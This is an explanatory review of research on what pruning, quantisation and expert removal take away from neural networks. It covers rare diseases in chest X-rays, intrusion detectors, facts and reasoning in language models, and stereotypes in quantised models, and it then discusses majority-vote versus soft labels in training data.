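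The comparison by age is easier to interpret because both groups began with similar error rates. The error rate rose from 5.2% to 6.2% for younger faces, the larger group, and from 5.7% to 7.8% for older faces, about twice as large an increase.

These gaps may also depend on how the networks were trained. *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023), a later study of magnitude pruning on CelebA, used relatively long training because this gave higher accuracy and lower measured bias.

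### Rare diseases

Medical images are a better test of what happens to rare classes, because some diseases are hundreds of times more common than others. In *How Does Pruning Impact Long-Tailed Multi-Label Medical Image Classifiers?*, Holste, Jiang and colleagues (2023) used two collections of chest X-rays, with 112,120 and 257,018 images. They trained 30 networks on each collection and pruned them by magnitude, without retraining. They measured average precision for each disease, which is high when a network ranks X-rays showing the disease above those that don't.

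The average score across all diseases did not fall significantly until 65% sparsity in the smaller collection and 60% in the larger. Scores for rare diseases tended to fall first. Holste and colleagues compared the sparsity at which each disease had lost a fifth of its score with how often the disease occurred in training. The rank correlation, which would be 1 if the two orders matched exactly, was 0.61 in the smaller collection and 0.93 in the larger. At 95% sparsity, rare diseases had also lost a larger share of their original score, with a correlation of 0.75 in both collections.

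Pruning also tended to affect performance similarly for diseases that often appear in the same patients. Emphysema is much more common than pneumomediastinum, a condition in which air collects in the middle of the chest. From frequency alone, Holste and colleagues would have expected the two diseases' responses to pruning to differ by about 0.58 on their scale, but the actual difference was 0.18. The two conditions often occur together, so a network may use some of the same features for both, which would help it keep recognising the rarer one after pruning.

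These experiments used only magnitude pruning and one network design. Khalid and colleagues compared four pruning methods and added a second network design and a collection of skin images. With 20 levels of sparsity and three training runs, this gave 960 configurations. They also found that performance on rarer diseases declined earlier. The rarest chest condition had 88 training images and the most common label had 44,625. For the skin images, the range was 203 to 10,944.

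The 960 configurations use two collections of images, so they are not independent tests. One of them, the chest X-rays, is also the smaller collection in Holste and colleagues' study. SNIP preserved performance best overall, but only the SNIP and GraSP networks were trained after pruning, so SNIP's advantage may have come from that training rather than from which weights it removed.

Measuring losses as a share of average precision, as both studies do, can also exaggerate the harm to rare classes relative to common ones. A network that ranks images at random still scores roughly the proportion of images with the label. In the chest X-ray test set that Khalid and colleagues used, this is about 0.38 for "No Finding", which applies to 8,015 of the 21,081 images, and about 0.003 for calcification of the aorta, which appears in 55. If pruning destroyed the network completely, "No Finding" would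 keep a good part of its score while calcification would lose nearly all of its own, even though the network could no longer recognise either.

The problem is worst at 95% sparsity and for random pruning, which ruined the networks even at low sparsity. It probably does not explain the whole pattern, because it matters less at the moderate losses where performance on diseases first began to decline, and because most diseases are much rarer than "No Finding".

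For each X-ray, Holste and colleagues compared how the uncompressed networks and the networks at 90% sparsity ranked the possible diseases, a comparison that does not depend on average precision. They then selected the 5% of images on which the two sets of networks agreed least. The five rarest classes were 3 to 15 times more common among these images than among the rest, and images with four or more diseases were 3.2 times more common.

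Six radiologists then examined 240 X-rays, half of them from the selected 5%. They rated the selected images slightly harder to diagnose (2.5 on a five-point scale, against 2.05 for the others) and slightly lower in quality. They fully agreed with the label on 55% of the selected images and 57.5% of the others. None of these differences was statistically significant, so the radiologists' assessments, unlike those of the ImageNet volunteers, provide little evidence that the affected images were mislabelled or unclear.

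Khalid and colleagues also checked whether the pruned networks still based their answers on the same parts of an image. They used Grad-CAM, which highlights the regions that most influence a network's answer, and measured how much the highlighted regions overlapped before and after pruning. The overlap depended mainly on the pruning method, with no consistent difference between common and rare diseases. Pruning can therefore change which parts of an image a network relies on to diagnose common diseases too, and per-class accuracy might not reveal this.

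### An intrusion detector with a starved input layer

A loss that looks like forgetting sometimes has a simpler cause. *Input-Layer Starvation* (Biswas, 2026) studies a small network that monitors internet-connected devices and sorts their traffic into 34 types, one harmless and 33 kinds of attack. Its input is a list of numbers describing the traffic, but it works like a small image classifier, sliding filters along the list to detect patterns.

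Biswas trained five such detectors, removed the smallest 80% of the weights in every layer and briefly retrained them. Accuracy fell from 70.8% to 55.2%, and macro-F1 fell from 0.542 to 0.271. Macro-F1 combines recall with the share of positive answers that are correct, and gives every class equal weight. Biswas counted a class as damaged if its recall fell by at least 10 points, and by more than twice the normal variation between training runs, in at least three of the five detectors. Seventeen of the 34 classes met this standard.

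The pruned detectors still detected attacks but misidentified their type. Recall fell by 82 points for one kind of attack by the Mirai botnet, a network of hijacked devices, and by 73 points for one that floods a web server with requests. The average share of harmless traffic flagged as an attack also rose from 28.6% to 56.3%. Because the pruned detectors labelled almost all traffic as attacks, a score for distinguishing attacks from harmless traffic could improve slightly.

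The cause was the first layer, which has only 192 weights, three for each of its 64 filters. Removing 80% of them leaves 38. About 29 filters lose all three weights and no longer receive any input, so the rest of the network has to work with what the other 35 detect. Biswas varied the number of weights left in this layer while keeping the later layers at 80% sparsity:

| First-layer weights left | Loss of macro-F1 | Damaged classes |
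|---|---|---|
| 192 (all) | 0.013 | 2 |
| 154 | 0.014 | 1 |
| 96 | 0.055 | 4 |
| 38 | 0.271 | 17 |
| 19 | 0.468 | 25 |
| 10 | 0.526 | 25 |

Keeping the whole first layer added only 154 weights to the roughly 5,800 that remained after uniform pruning, and prevented about 95% of the loss. Ranking all the network's weights together worked equally well, because it left 71% of the first layer in place. Biswas also tested a network of a different design, whose first layer has 9,984 weights. That network lost only 0.013 of macro-F1, even though it had fewer weights left overall than the damaged detector. When Biswas cut its first layer to 38 weights, it lost 0.323.

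The pruned detectors still had most of the knowledge they seemed to have lost. After each of the first two layers, the network subtracts a stored average from each filter's output and divides by a stored measure of spread. In the damaged detectors, some of the stored averages in the first layer were wrong. Biswas recomputed these values by running training data through the network, without using labels or changing any weights, and macro-F1 rose from 0.271 to 0.502. The same procedure raised one detector's score from 0.009 to 0.519.

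This differs from a general loss of rare classes because the damage depended mainly on which layer was pruned. Two classes still met the standard for damage when the first layer was left intact. Both were floods of traffic that closely resemble another type of flood in the data, so Biswas attributes the remaining loss to similarity between classes. Recall on SQL injection, an attack on databases, fell by only 5 points, and it fell no further when Biswas removed nearly the whole first layer, probably because the unpruned detectors recognised very few of these attacks to begin with.

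On a second, smaller dataset, protecting the first layer prevented about 75% of the damage, while recomputing the stored values recovered only 38%. The share of filters that still received input predicted the collapse better than the number of first-layer weights that remained, contrary to what Biswas had expected. With 38 first-layer weights left, a version with 32 filters lost 0.047 and a version with 128 filters lost 0.318. Uniform pruning at 80% disconnects about half of the filters at any width.

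Biswas does not claim to explain the results of Hooker and colleagues. Their networks have thousands of weights in the first layer, and their pruning program normally leaves that layer alone. Biswas's explanation is also less likely to apply to magnitude pruning in the two medical studies, because both ranked weights across the whole network. But neither study retrained its networks after magnitude pruning, so retraining the remaining weights might have recovered some of the performance lost on rare diseases.

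## What compressed language models lose first

In the chest X-ray experiments, pruning tended to damage the recognition of rare diseases before common ones. Researchers disagree about whether compressed language models similarly lose obscure facts before famous ones. Wu and colleagues found that accuracy falls by a larger proportion on well-known facts, which is evidence against this. But Wang and Bagci found in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression* that facts with rare answers disappear first.

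### Popular subjects and rare answers

Wu and colleagues compressed three models with 8 or 9 billion weights. Their methods included quantising to 2, 3 or 4 bits, pruning single weights and removing whole layers. Their main test, PopQA, has about 14,000 questions. They sorted these into three equal groups by how many people view the Wikipedia page of each question's subject.

Before compression, the models were about 30 percentage points more accurate on popular subjects than on obscure ones, and they remained more accurate on popular subjects after mild compression. But when Wu and colleagues tested 105 combinations of model and compression setting on PopQA, the models kept a larger share of their original accuracy on obscure subjects in 104 of them. The difference was small for most 4-bit quantisation and large for pruning that keeps a fixed number of weights in every small block. On a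 second test, with 18,171 questions about films, books, research and general knowledge, the models kept a larger share on obscure subjects in 82 of the 105 combinations.

Wang and Bagci sorted facts by their answers. They damaged eight models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, using three compression methods (Wanda, SparseGPT and GPTQ) and four random methods, which added noise to the weights, set weights to zero, silenced units or deleted layers. Then they asked for the capitals of 78 countries and the answers to a set of science questions. For each fact that the intact model got right, they calculated survival as the share of damaged versions that still got it right.

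The companies that train these models don't publish their training data, so Wang and Bagci counted how often each answer occurs in Dolma, an open collection of 2.6 trillion tokens. For capitals, they counted how often the country and its capital occur together. The rank correlation between frequency and survival had a median of 0.42 for capitals and 0.38 for science questions, and it was positive in every model. These correlations are moderate, so many rare answers survived and many common ones did not. For looking up a code written in the prompt, which requires no stored knowledge, the correlation was only 0.08.

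The search index returned a count of zero for Bulgaria with Sofia and for Italy with Rome, although each pair occurs hundreds of thousands of times. After Wang and Bagci corrected the two counts, the correlation for capitals rose to 0.48.

### Can both findings be right?

Wang and Bagci argue that which facts a compressed language model loses first depends on the frequency of the answer, not the popularity of the subject. These can differ. Albert Einstein is famous, but his birthplace, Ulm, appears in far fewer texts than he does. A question about which sport a little-known footballer plays has an obscure subject but a common answer.

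Their capitals test supports this. When they held the frequency of the country constant, facts with more frequent capitals survived better, with correlations of 0.48 to 0.70 across models. When they held the frequency of the capital constant, the frequency of the country made little difference (−0.22 to 0.18).

They also point out that a correct answer does not always show knowledge. A model that answers "football" whenever it doesn't recognise an athlete will often be right, and compression may leave that behaviour intact. The invented numbers below, based on 1,000 questions in each group, show how this could affect retention.

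| | Correct before | Correct after | Absolute loss | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular subjects | 600 | 480 | 12 points | 80% |
| Obscure subjects, no default answers | 150 | 90 | 6 points | 60% |
| Obscure subjects, 100 default answers | 150 | 125 | 2.5 points | 83% |

The first two rows show that absolute loss and retention can rank groups in opposite ways. Popular subjects lose twice as many points as obscure ones, but a smaller share of what they had. In the last row, the model keeps all 100 default answers but loses half of the 50 facts it knew. Its retention is still 83%, higher than for popular subjects.

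On PopQA, obscure subjects started with lower accuracy than well-known ones and kept a larger share of it, so they lost less in both absolute and relative terms. The choice between these measures therefore cannot explain the disagreement there.

Wang and Bagci also say that Wu and colleagues did not restrict their comparison to facts the intact model knew. This is true of retention, but Wu and colleagues also measured how many of the original model's correct answers became wrong. After they removed 5% of a model's layers, 19.1% of its correct answers about obscure subjects became wrong, compared with 38–40% for the other two groups, so leaving out questions that the original model got wrong doesn't reverse the PopQA result. The order of the groups was less consistent on their second test.

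Default answers could still explain it, because this measure, too, counts a default answer as correct when it happens to be right. Researchers could check by measuring how common each PopQA answer is, but Wang and Bagci did not test Wu and colleagues' data. Their own evidence about answer frequency comes from two tasks where the answers are a word or a short phrase.

Damaged models seem to drift towards familiar answers. When a damaged model wrongly named another capital on the list, that capital was more frequent than the correct one in 62–100% of cases, depending on the model, but only 2–11% of wrong answers were of this kind. Wrong answers may also come with little sign of doubt. After mild or moderate compression, Wu and colleagues measured a median confidence of about 0.4 to 0.6 in newly wrong answers, on a scale from 0 to 1.

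### Margins, and where the order breaks down

A rare answer may be easier to lose because the model prefers it only slightly to the alternatives. Wang and Bagci define an answer's margin as the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of the best wrong candidate. If damage changes the margin m by a random amount of typical size σ, the answer stays correct as long as

m + σ × ξ > 0

where ξ is a random number. The chance of survival therefore depends only on m ÷ σ. Suppose that ξ follows a normal distribution and that two answers have margins of 4 and 1. When σ is 1, damage overturns the answer with the larger margin about 0.003% of the time and the other about 16% of the time. When σ is 2, the figures are about 2% and 31%.

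Tasks with smaller average margins failed earlier in every model, and the margin explained a median of 63% of the differences between tasks. The margin was much worse at predicting which facts within a task compression would remove, with correlations of 0.09 to 0.13. A fact's survival under random damage was a better predictor, with correlations of 0.58 to 0.71.

Wang and Bagci recorded their predictions before running the tests, and several failed. They expected different models to lose tasks in a similar order under each compression method. The median correlation between models was 0.92 for Wanda and 0.93 for SparseGPT, but only 0.095 for GPTQ. Within a single model, tasks were lost under GPTQ in roughly the same order as under random damage. The GPTQ estimate is less certain because each model had only three or four GPTQ settings, compared with eight for each pruning method. Still, a developer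 can't assume that two GPTQ models will lose tasks in the same order.

The other important prediction that failed was about long answers. Wang and Bagci tested four models on mathematics with written steps, programming, instruction following and function calling, in which a model writes a command for another program. They predicted that at least 75% of the 16 combinations of task and model would have roughly the same rank in fragility under noise and under Wanda, but only 10 (62.5%) did. In three of the four models, written mathematics was more fragile under Wanda than under noise. They therefore limit their claims to short answers.

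### Knowledge and reasoning

*UNICOMP* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) compares seven ways of pruning, quantising and distilling language models, and concludes that compression largely preserves factual knowledge but damages reasoning, instruction following and performance in other languages. After the pruning method Wanda removed half of its weights, LLaMA-3.1-8B kept 84% of its score on knowledge tests and 40% of its score on reasoning tests.

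Part of this gap comes from how the tests work. The knowledge tests are multiple choice, so a model that knows none of the answers still gets some right by guessing. MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, has four options per question, so guessing scores about 25%. GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, requires the model to produce a number, so guessing scores almost nothing. The table below subtracts 25 points from the MMLU scores before calculating retention in the third column.

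| LLaMA-3.1-8B | MMLU accuracy | MMLU retention | MMLU retention above chance | GSM8K retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.4% | – | – | – |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 61.4% | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Wanda, half the weights | 40.6% | 66% | 43% | 25% |
| Wanda, two of every four weights | 27.6% | 45% | 7% | 6% |
| Minitron-Depth | 60.9% | 99% | 99% | 39% |

When Wanda removes exactly two of every four weights, the model scores 27.6% on MMLU, barely better than guessing, but its uncorrected retention is 45%. After correction for guessing, the model retains almost nothing on either test, and the gap between knowledge and reasoning disappears. Guessing also inflates the reasoning score, which includes GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. The model with half its weights removed scored 23.3% on that test, no better than guessing, but this still counts as 70% retention.

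Wang and Bagci recalculated 13 published rankings of which tasks compression harms most. In nine of them, the differences between tasks shrank, vanished or reversed once they corrected for guessing or compared tasks with the same answer format.

Minitron-Depth's developers removed half of the original model's layers and then trained the smaller model to imitate the original. It lost almost nothing on MMLU but more than half of its GSM8K accuracy, a result that guessing can't explain. Minitron-Width, which has narrower layers instead of fewer, did better on GSM8K (51.6% against 30.0%) and slightly worse on MMLU. Von Rad and colleagues removed layers at different positions and concluded that reduced depth itself was the likely cause of the weaker reasoning.

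Small errors may also add up over several steps. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time solves about 85% of eight-step problems, but only about 56% if its accuracy per step falls to 93%. Wang and Bagci found that addition became more fragile with each extra number, in all 20 combinations of model and damage that they could measure. The answer format stayed the same, so it cannot explain this result.

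Some compressed models lose little of their reasoning ability. Under 4-bit GPTQ, Qwen-2.5-7B kept about 99% of its score on both knowledge and reasoning. In pruned models, some of the loss depends on the calibration data. Calibrating one pruned model with reasoning examples raised its GSM8K accuracy from 36.9% to 55%.

### Choosing an answer and producing one

A compressed model can sometimes pick the correct answer from a list but fail to give it when asked directly. Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Benchmark Illusion*, tested this by asking Qwen3-8B the same 200 questions in both ways, in each of nine languages. They used Wanda to prune half of the model's weights, then examined the questions that the original model had answered correctly in both formats.

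After pruning, the model could still choose the correct answer but could no longer produce it for 12% of these questions in English, 39% in Swahili and 50% in Bengali. Using wrong options that closely resembled the correct answer barely changed the overall result. The pattern also appeared in Mistral-7B and Phi-3-mini, two models from other developers.

One question was when the Azores were discovered. The original model answered "Around 1427" and the pruned model answered "the 15th century". Wen and colleagues count the second answer as an error because it does not contain the expected text, although it is true and merely less precise. Some of the failures may therefore be changes in the precision or form of the model's answers.

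Their other measurements suggest that the pruned model was still close to producing many of the answers it missed. A language model generates text one token at a time, and in this test it always took the most probable token. For questions that the pruned model could answer only from a list, the first token of the correct answer had a median rank of 3.5, compared with 17 for questions that the original model had already failed.

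Wen and colleagues then sampled ten answers per question from the models instead of always taking the most probable token. Pruning lowered the accuracy of the most probable answer from 46.9% to 37.8%, but the share of questions with at least one correct answer among the ten samples fell only from 57.0% to 56.3%. The damage would be much less noticeable to a user who can check ten answers than to one who sees only one.

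At least one of ten samples contained the correct answer for 59% of the Swahili questions that the pruned model had failed, but for only 12% of the Bengali and Telugu ones. Smaller Qwen models also lost the ability to choose the correct answer from a list, so they may have lost more of the answers themselves. Every question came with a passage to read, so these experiments test reading and answering more than recall of facts stored in the weights.

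Wang and Bagci used questions without passages for most of their tests and also found that choosing an answer is more robust than producing one. They describe the decline by

retention above chance ≈ exp(−n × h)

where h is the strength of the damage and n is the fragility of a task in a particular answer format. Under compression, fragility was typically 1.4 times as high for writing a short answer as for choosing one. It was 2.1 times as high for putting the answer in JSON, a structured format that programs can read, and 6.5 times as high for writing the answer twice with a comma between.

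By this formula, damage that leaves 80% of the ability to choose an answer would leave about 73% of the ability to write it, 63% of the ability to write it in JSON and 23% of the ability to write it twice. Most of the difference comes from the required format. At moderate levels of random damage, 83% of the failed responses in the task of writing an answer twice broke the format. Of these, 79% still contained the correct answer, but a program that accepts only the exact format would reject them all.

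### Losses in other languages

Pruning a model with English calibration text can harm its performance much more in other languages than in English. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the accuracy of direct answers fell by 1.1 percentage points in English and 21.3 in Swahili. Accuracy improved when they used calibration data with equal amounts of each language, but the gap between choosing and producing answers stayed almost the same.

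Von Rad and colleagues likewise conclude that compression harms other languages more than English, but their evidence is mixed. Their multilingual score averages results from BBQ, which measures social bias, and Global-MMLU-Lite, which asks MMLU questions in 14 languages. With 4-bit GPTQ, LLaMA-3.1-8B kept 88% of its accuracy on Global-MMLU-Lite and all of its accuracy on MMLU. After Wanda removed half its weights, the model kept 73% of its accuracy on Global-MMLU-Lite and only 66% on MMLU.

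The comparison shows no consistent advantage for English, although it is inexact because the multilingual test has fewer questions than MMLU. Von Rad and colleagues also found no consistent extra loss in languages with little training data. The test's multiple-choice format may hide the kind of damage that Wen and colleagues found in direct answers.

For quantised models too, the result depends on the test. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) compares five quantisation methods. Scores changed less in English than in other languages on a question-answering test of social bias and on a test with harmful instructions. But English scores varied more than French ones on CrowS-Pairs, which measures whether a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to a similar one.

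### Stereotypes in open answers

Tests of social bias also give different results depending on whether the model chooses an answer or writes one. *QuantiBias* (Ferrara, 2026) tested Qwen3.6-27B at precisions from 16 bits per weight down to about one. At every quantised level, the model refused about 98% of harmful requests and scored about 97% on BBQ questions where the correct choice is to say there isn't enough information to answer.

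Ferrara then asked open questions that did not call for generalising about a group. In one, a landlord wanted advice about tenants who were late with the rent, some students and some middle-aged. A separate model judged the answers and found a stereotype in roughly one in four. For example, the one-bit version replied to a Russian prompt that studies show that women have more developed emotional intelligence.

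It is unclear whether compression made this worse. The independent judge found stereotypes in 23.8% of answers at four bits, 26.7% at an intermediate level and 26.6% at one bit. A smaller judge from the same family as the tested model found far fewer, but its figures rose with compression, from 4.2% to 5.3% to 7.8%. *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* (Ferrara, 2026), an article about the same research, warns that more compression does not reliably make a model more biased.

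The independent judge's figures start at four bits, so they don't show that compression raised the rate above the original model's. Ferrara reports the gap between open answers and standard tests at every precision, so compression may not have caused it. He argues that quantisation leaves the weights that matter for bias unprotected because calibration data contains no information about bias. The nearly flat rate gives this explanation little support. Letting the models reason before answering roughly halved the stereotypes in Qwen but made no difference in Gemma.

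Wu and colleagues found clearer changes when they measured groups separately. They used WinoBias, which tests whether a model links occupations with stereotypical pronouns. After quantisation to three bits with one method, stereotypical choices rose by about 6 percentage points for male pronouns and fell by about 4 for female pronouns, while the overall score hardly changed.

The occupation that changed most was "secretary". After SparseGPT removed two of every four weights from Llama-3.1-8B, stereotypical choices for this occupation fell by 53 points (95% confidence interval 14 to 78), compared with 2 points overall. WinoBias covers 40 occupations, and picking out the one that changed most tends to exaggerate the effect.

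General performance also seems to be a poor guide to safety and fairness after compression. Von Rad and colleagues compared 17 combinations of model and compression method. Retained performance had a correlation of −0.04 with retained safety, 0.36 with retained fairness and 0.33 with retained privacy. The fairness and privacy correlations were not statistically significant. With only 17 combinations, however, the study could easily have missed a real but moderate relationship.

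### Removing or merging experts

Many large language models are mixture-of-experts models. In each layer that contains experts, a small network called the router scores them for every token. Only the highest-scoring experts process the token, and the layer combines their outputs:

layer output = g₁ × f₁ + g₂ × f₂ + …

Here f is an expert's output and g is its gate, the weight the router gives it. The gates of the chosen experts add up to 1, and all other gates are zero. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, has 128 experts in each of its 48 layers and uses eight of them per layer for each token. Skipping the other experts saves computation, but they still take up memory, so developers try to reduce the number of experts by deleting some or merging similar ones.

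Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, argue that merging causes an error that no choice of merged expert can remove. Common merging methods average the weights of two experts and give the new expert the sum of their gates. The router can then no longer change the balance between the two from one token to the next. If r is the first expert's share of the two gates, and the merged expert always uses a fixed share α, then

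error = average of (g₁ + g₂)² × (r − α)² × ‖f₁ − f₂‖²

The best fixed share is about the average of r. The error is zero only if the router always mixes the experts in the same proportion or the experts give the same output.

Suppose one expert outputs 10, the other outputs 0, and their gates add up to 1. The first expert's gate is 0.9 on common inputs, which make up 99% of the total, so the correct output is 9. Its gate is 0.1 on rare inputs, so the correct output is 1. The merged expert uses the average gate, 0.892, so it always outputs 8.92, which is almost right for common inputs but badly wrong for rare ones.

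Deleting the second expert would be no better here. If the first expert took over the second's gate, the output would be 10 for every input. Lasby and colleagues accept that neither method is best in all cases. Their argument for deletion applies mainly to models with many experts per layer, where each gate is small and the router varies the mixture a lot. In those models, deletion affects only the tokens that would have used the deleted expert, and the router can still control the remaining experts separately.

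The derivation treats the merged expert's output as a fixed mixture of the original outputs, which is only approximately true, and it assumes no retraining after merging. Measurements on four models gave the derivation some support. In models with many experts, merging made the experts' outputs more alike, especially in the later layers, where experts are more specialised.

Lasby and colleagues also propose a score for deciding which experts to delete:

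score of expert j = average of g_j × ‖f_j‖ over the tokens that use expert j

The REAP score averages an expert's contribution over only the tokens routed to it, so an expert does not get a low score merely because the router seldom uses it. Suppose one expert contributes 5 on 1% of tokens and another contributes 1 on half of them. Over 100 tokens, their total contributions are 5 and 50, so pruning by total contribution would remove the first expert. Their REAP scores are 5 and 1, so pruning by REAP score keeps it. However, the score will be unreliable if very few calibration tokens are routed to an expert.

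Earlier studies had found that merging experts worked better than deleting them, as measured by perplexity and multiple-choice tests. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and a perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Lasby and colleagues found that deletion worked better when models had to write programs, solve maths problems or write stories. After they deleted half the experts from two very large models, Qwen3-Coder-480B and Kimi-K2, accuracy on programming tasks fell by no more than 2%. That result does not rule out larger losses in other skills.

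The number of experts deleted is a poor predictor of the damage. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) reports that deleting three experts from Qwen3-30B-A3B raised its perplexity from 8.70 to 59.86, while deleting three others changed almost nothing. This kind of loss affects ordinary text, so it shows up immediately in an average score.

The loss of a specialised expert is easier to miss. According to *Mosaic Pruning* (2025), a model's specialised skills can collapse when developers use a single general collection of text to decide which experts to keep. An expert that works mainly on mathematics or computer code may contribute little on such text, so removing it would barely change perplexity on the same kind of text.

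## Removing disagreement from labels and training data

Compression removes parts of a model after training. Developers can also remove alternatives before training, from the data itself. They often ask several people, called annotators, to label the same photograph or comment, then keep only the majority label. They may also discard examples that look wrong, unhelpful or badly written.

### What a split vote teaches a network

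Suppose three of five annotators call a comment harmless and two call it a threat. Majority voting gives the comment the single label "harmless", known as a hard label, just as it would if all five had called it harmless. A soft label keeps the shares, 0.6 for "harmless" and 0.4 for "threat".

Most classifiers learn by reducing a loss called cross-entropy. For this comment it is

loss = −p × ln(q) − (1 − p) × ln(1 − q)

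where p is the label's value for "harmless" and q is the probability that the network gives to "harmless". With the majority label, p is 1 and the loss keeps falling as q approaches 1. With the soft label, p is 0.6 and the loss is lowest when q is also 0.6.

| Network's probability for "harmless" | Loss with majority label | Loss with soft label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
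| 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.98 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.85 |

A network that gives a comment a 0.6 probability of being harmless and one that gives it 0.99 both label it "harmless", so they get the same accuracy. The difference matters when somebody uses the probability. If a website has human moderators review every comment with at least a 30% chance of being a threat, they will review this comment with the first network but not with the second.

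A network reaches these values only if it fits each comment separately. If it can't tell a group of similar comments apart, it learns the average of their labels. Suppose each annotator independently has a 60% chance of calling any comment in the group harmless. A majority vote among five annotators will then label about 68% of the comments harmless, and a vote among 51 will label about 93% harmless. Majority voting exaggerates agreement, and adding annotators makes this worse. Picking one annotator's label at random for each comment would give 60% on average.

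### Error, ambiguity and perspective

Whether the two dissenting votes are worth keeping depends on why the annotators disagreed. Someone may have misread the comment or clicked the wrong button. The comment may be ambiguous, so that a careful reader could choose either label. Or the annotators may have different standards for what counts as a threat, and would give the same answers if asked again. Only the errors should be removed, but soft labels keep them along with the other disagreements. If one annotator in five clicks the wrong button, the soft label trains the network to give a wrong answer a probability of 20%.

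Some disagreements depend on who is judging. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) describes earlier research in which feminist and anti-racist activists systematically disagreed with crowd workers about hate speech. In another study, people from the communities discussed in gang-related tweets drew on their own experience and labelled them differently from graduate students. Few such people work on general crowd-work platforms, so a majority vote will usually go against them. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a literature review, calls majority voting "a primary site of demographic discrimination".

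A single split vote is much weaker evidence. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) found that classifiers trained on majority labels were overconfident about posts on the boundary between hateful and merely offensive. But it warns that a 2–1 split could mean one annotator misread the post. The dataset, HateXplain, has no demographic information about its annotators that could help settle this, and the experiments used only one type of model.

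Asking the same people again partly tests whether disagreement reflects lasting differences of perspective. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of answers from a language model and repeated the task three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. The choices that changed can't reflect lasting differences of perspective, although ten people are too few for more than a rough estimate of how common such changes are. A stable judgement may also be wrong, since an annotator who misunderstood the instructions may repeat the same mistake.

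### Soft labels for photographs

Many of the photographs most affected by pruning in Hooker and colleagues' experiments had more than one plausible label. In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) tested whether networks learn better from the full range of labels that people give to such images. They built a dataset called CIFAR-10H by asking 2,571 people to sort images from the CIFAR-10 test set into its ten categories, collecting about 51 judgements for each of the 10,000 images.

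Peterson and colleagues trained eight network designs on these images, once with the original hard labels and once with the human distributions. They tested the networks on the 50,000 images that normally serve as CIFAR-10's training set. Training on the human distributions raised average accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5%. On ImageNet-Far, a set of less closely related photographs that includes zebras under the label "horse", accuracy rose from 49.4% to 51.4%.

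Peterson and colleagues present the larger gain on ImageNet-Far as evidence that human labels help more under distribution shift. However, the human labels removed a smaller share of the errors on ImageNet-Far (about 4%) than on ordinary images (about 6%). The networks' probabilities support the claim better. Cross-entropy fell by 29% on ordinary images and 38% on ImageNet-Far, partly because networks trained on human labels were much less confident when they were wrong.

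The same distinction matters for adversarial attacks, which change an image's pixels slightly to cause an error. Peterson and colleagues first tried an attack that makes a single change in the direction that raises the loss. Human labels improved accuracy under this attack in five of the eight designs, by up to 12 percentage points, and lowered it in two. They gave almost no protection against a stronger attack that repeats the step many times, which reduced accuracy to 1% with human labels and 0% with hard labels. The loss rose more slowly with human labels, but a network can have a lower loss simply because it is less certain of its wrong answers.

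Peterson and colleagues also tested whether any soft label would have worked as well. Models trained with the same average distribution for every image in a class matched human judgements less closely than models trained with each image's own distribution. Drawing one hard label at random from the human votes each time an image appeared in training worked about as well as using the soft label. For the network design VGG, cross-entropy on a set of new photographs was 0.62 with ordinary labels and 0.49 with either soft labels or randomly drawn hard labels. The benefit therefore comes from keeping the minority votes in their true proportion, which developers can also do by drawing hard labels at random from the votes.

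### Do the gains hold up?

Collecting more votes can also correct a wrong label, which would help even if the developer kept only the majority label. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, separated this effect from that of keeping the disagreement. They collected about six new judgements per image for a sample of handwritten digits, then trained small networks on the original labels, the new majority labels or the new soft labels.

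On digits where the annotators disagreed, one of these networks scored 72.5% when trained on the original labels, 69.8% on the new majority labels, and 73.7% or 74.7% on two versions of the soft labels. All scores count the original label as correct. Soft labels improved accuracy where relabelling alone did not, although scores varied by up to two points between training runs. Pavlovic and colleagues conclude that the greater benefit is better calibration on difficult images. Calibration here is how closely the network's probabilities match how often people choose each answer, rather than how often each answer is right.

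*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) compared hard and soft labels on a difficult subset of CIFAR-10H, on ChaosNLI, where annotators judge whether one sentence follows from another, and on POPQUORN, where they rate politeness. Each method was trained ten times. The last two columns show the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the amount by which the soft-label loss exceeds its lowest possible value. It is zero when the network's probabilities equal the shares of annotators who chose each label.

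| Dataset | Accuracy, hard labels | Accuracy, soft labels | Divergence, hard labels | Divergence, soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H, difficult subset | 78.5% | 78.1% | 0.596 | 0.406 |
| ChaosNLI | 51.8% | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.319 |
| POPQUORN | 52.0% | 52.0% | 0.430 | 0.361 |

Soft labels brought the predicted probabilities closer to the share of annotators who chose each label on every dataset, but improved accuracy on only one. Singh and colleagues report an average reduction in divergence of 32%, but the reductions they list are 32%, 13% and 16%, which average about 20%.

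Singh and colleagues' CIFAR-10H result is compatible with the one-point gain in accuracy that Peterson and colleagues found. Accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 2.5 points, so ten runs could easily miss a gain of that size. Singh and colleagues also trained only a small classifier on top of a fixed network, so the labels could affect less of the model. The older finding about probabilities has held up well, but the gain in accuracy is small and depends on the dataset.

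### Predicting each annotator

A soft label shows that two of five people dissented, but not whether the same people dissent every time. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues kept this information by training a network to predict each annotator's labels separately. They used 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, which 18 annotators had labelled as hate speech or not, with about three labels per post.

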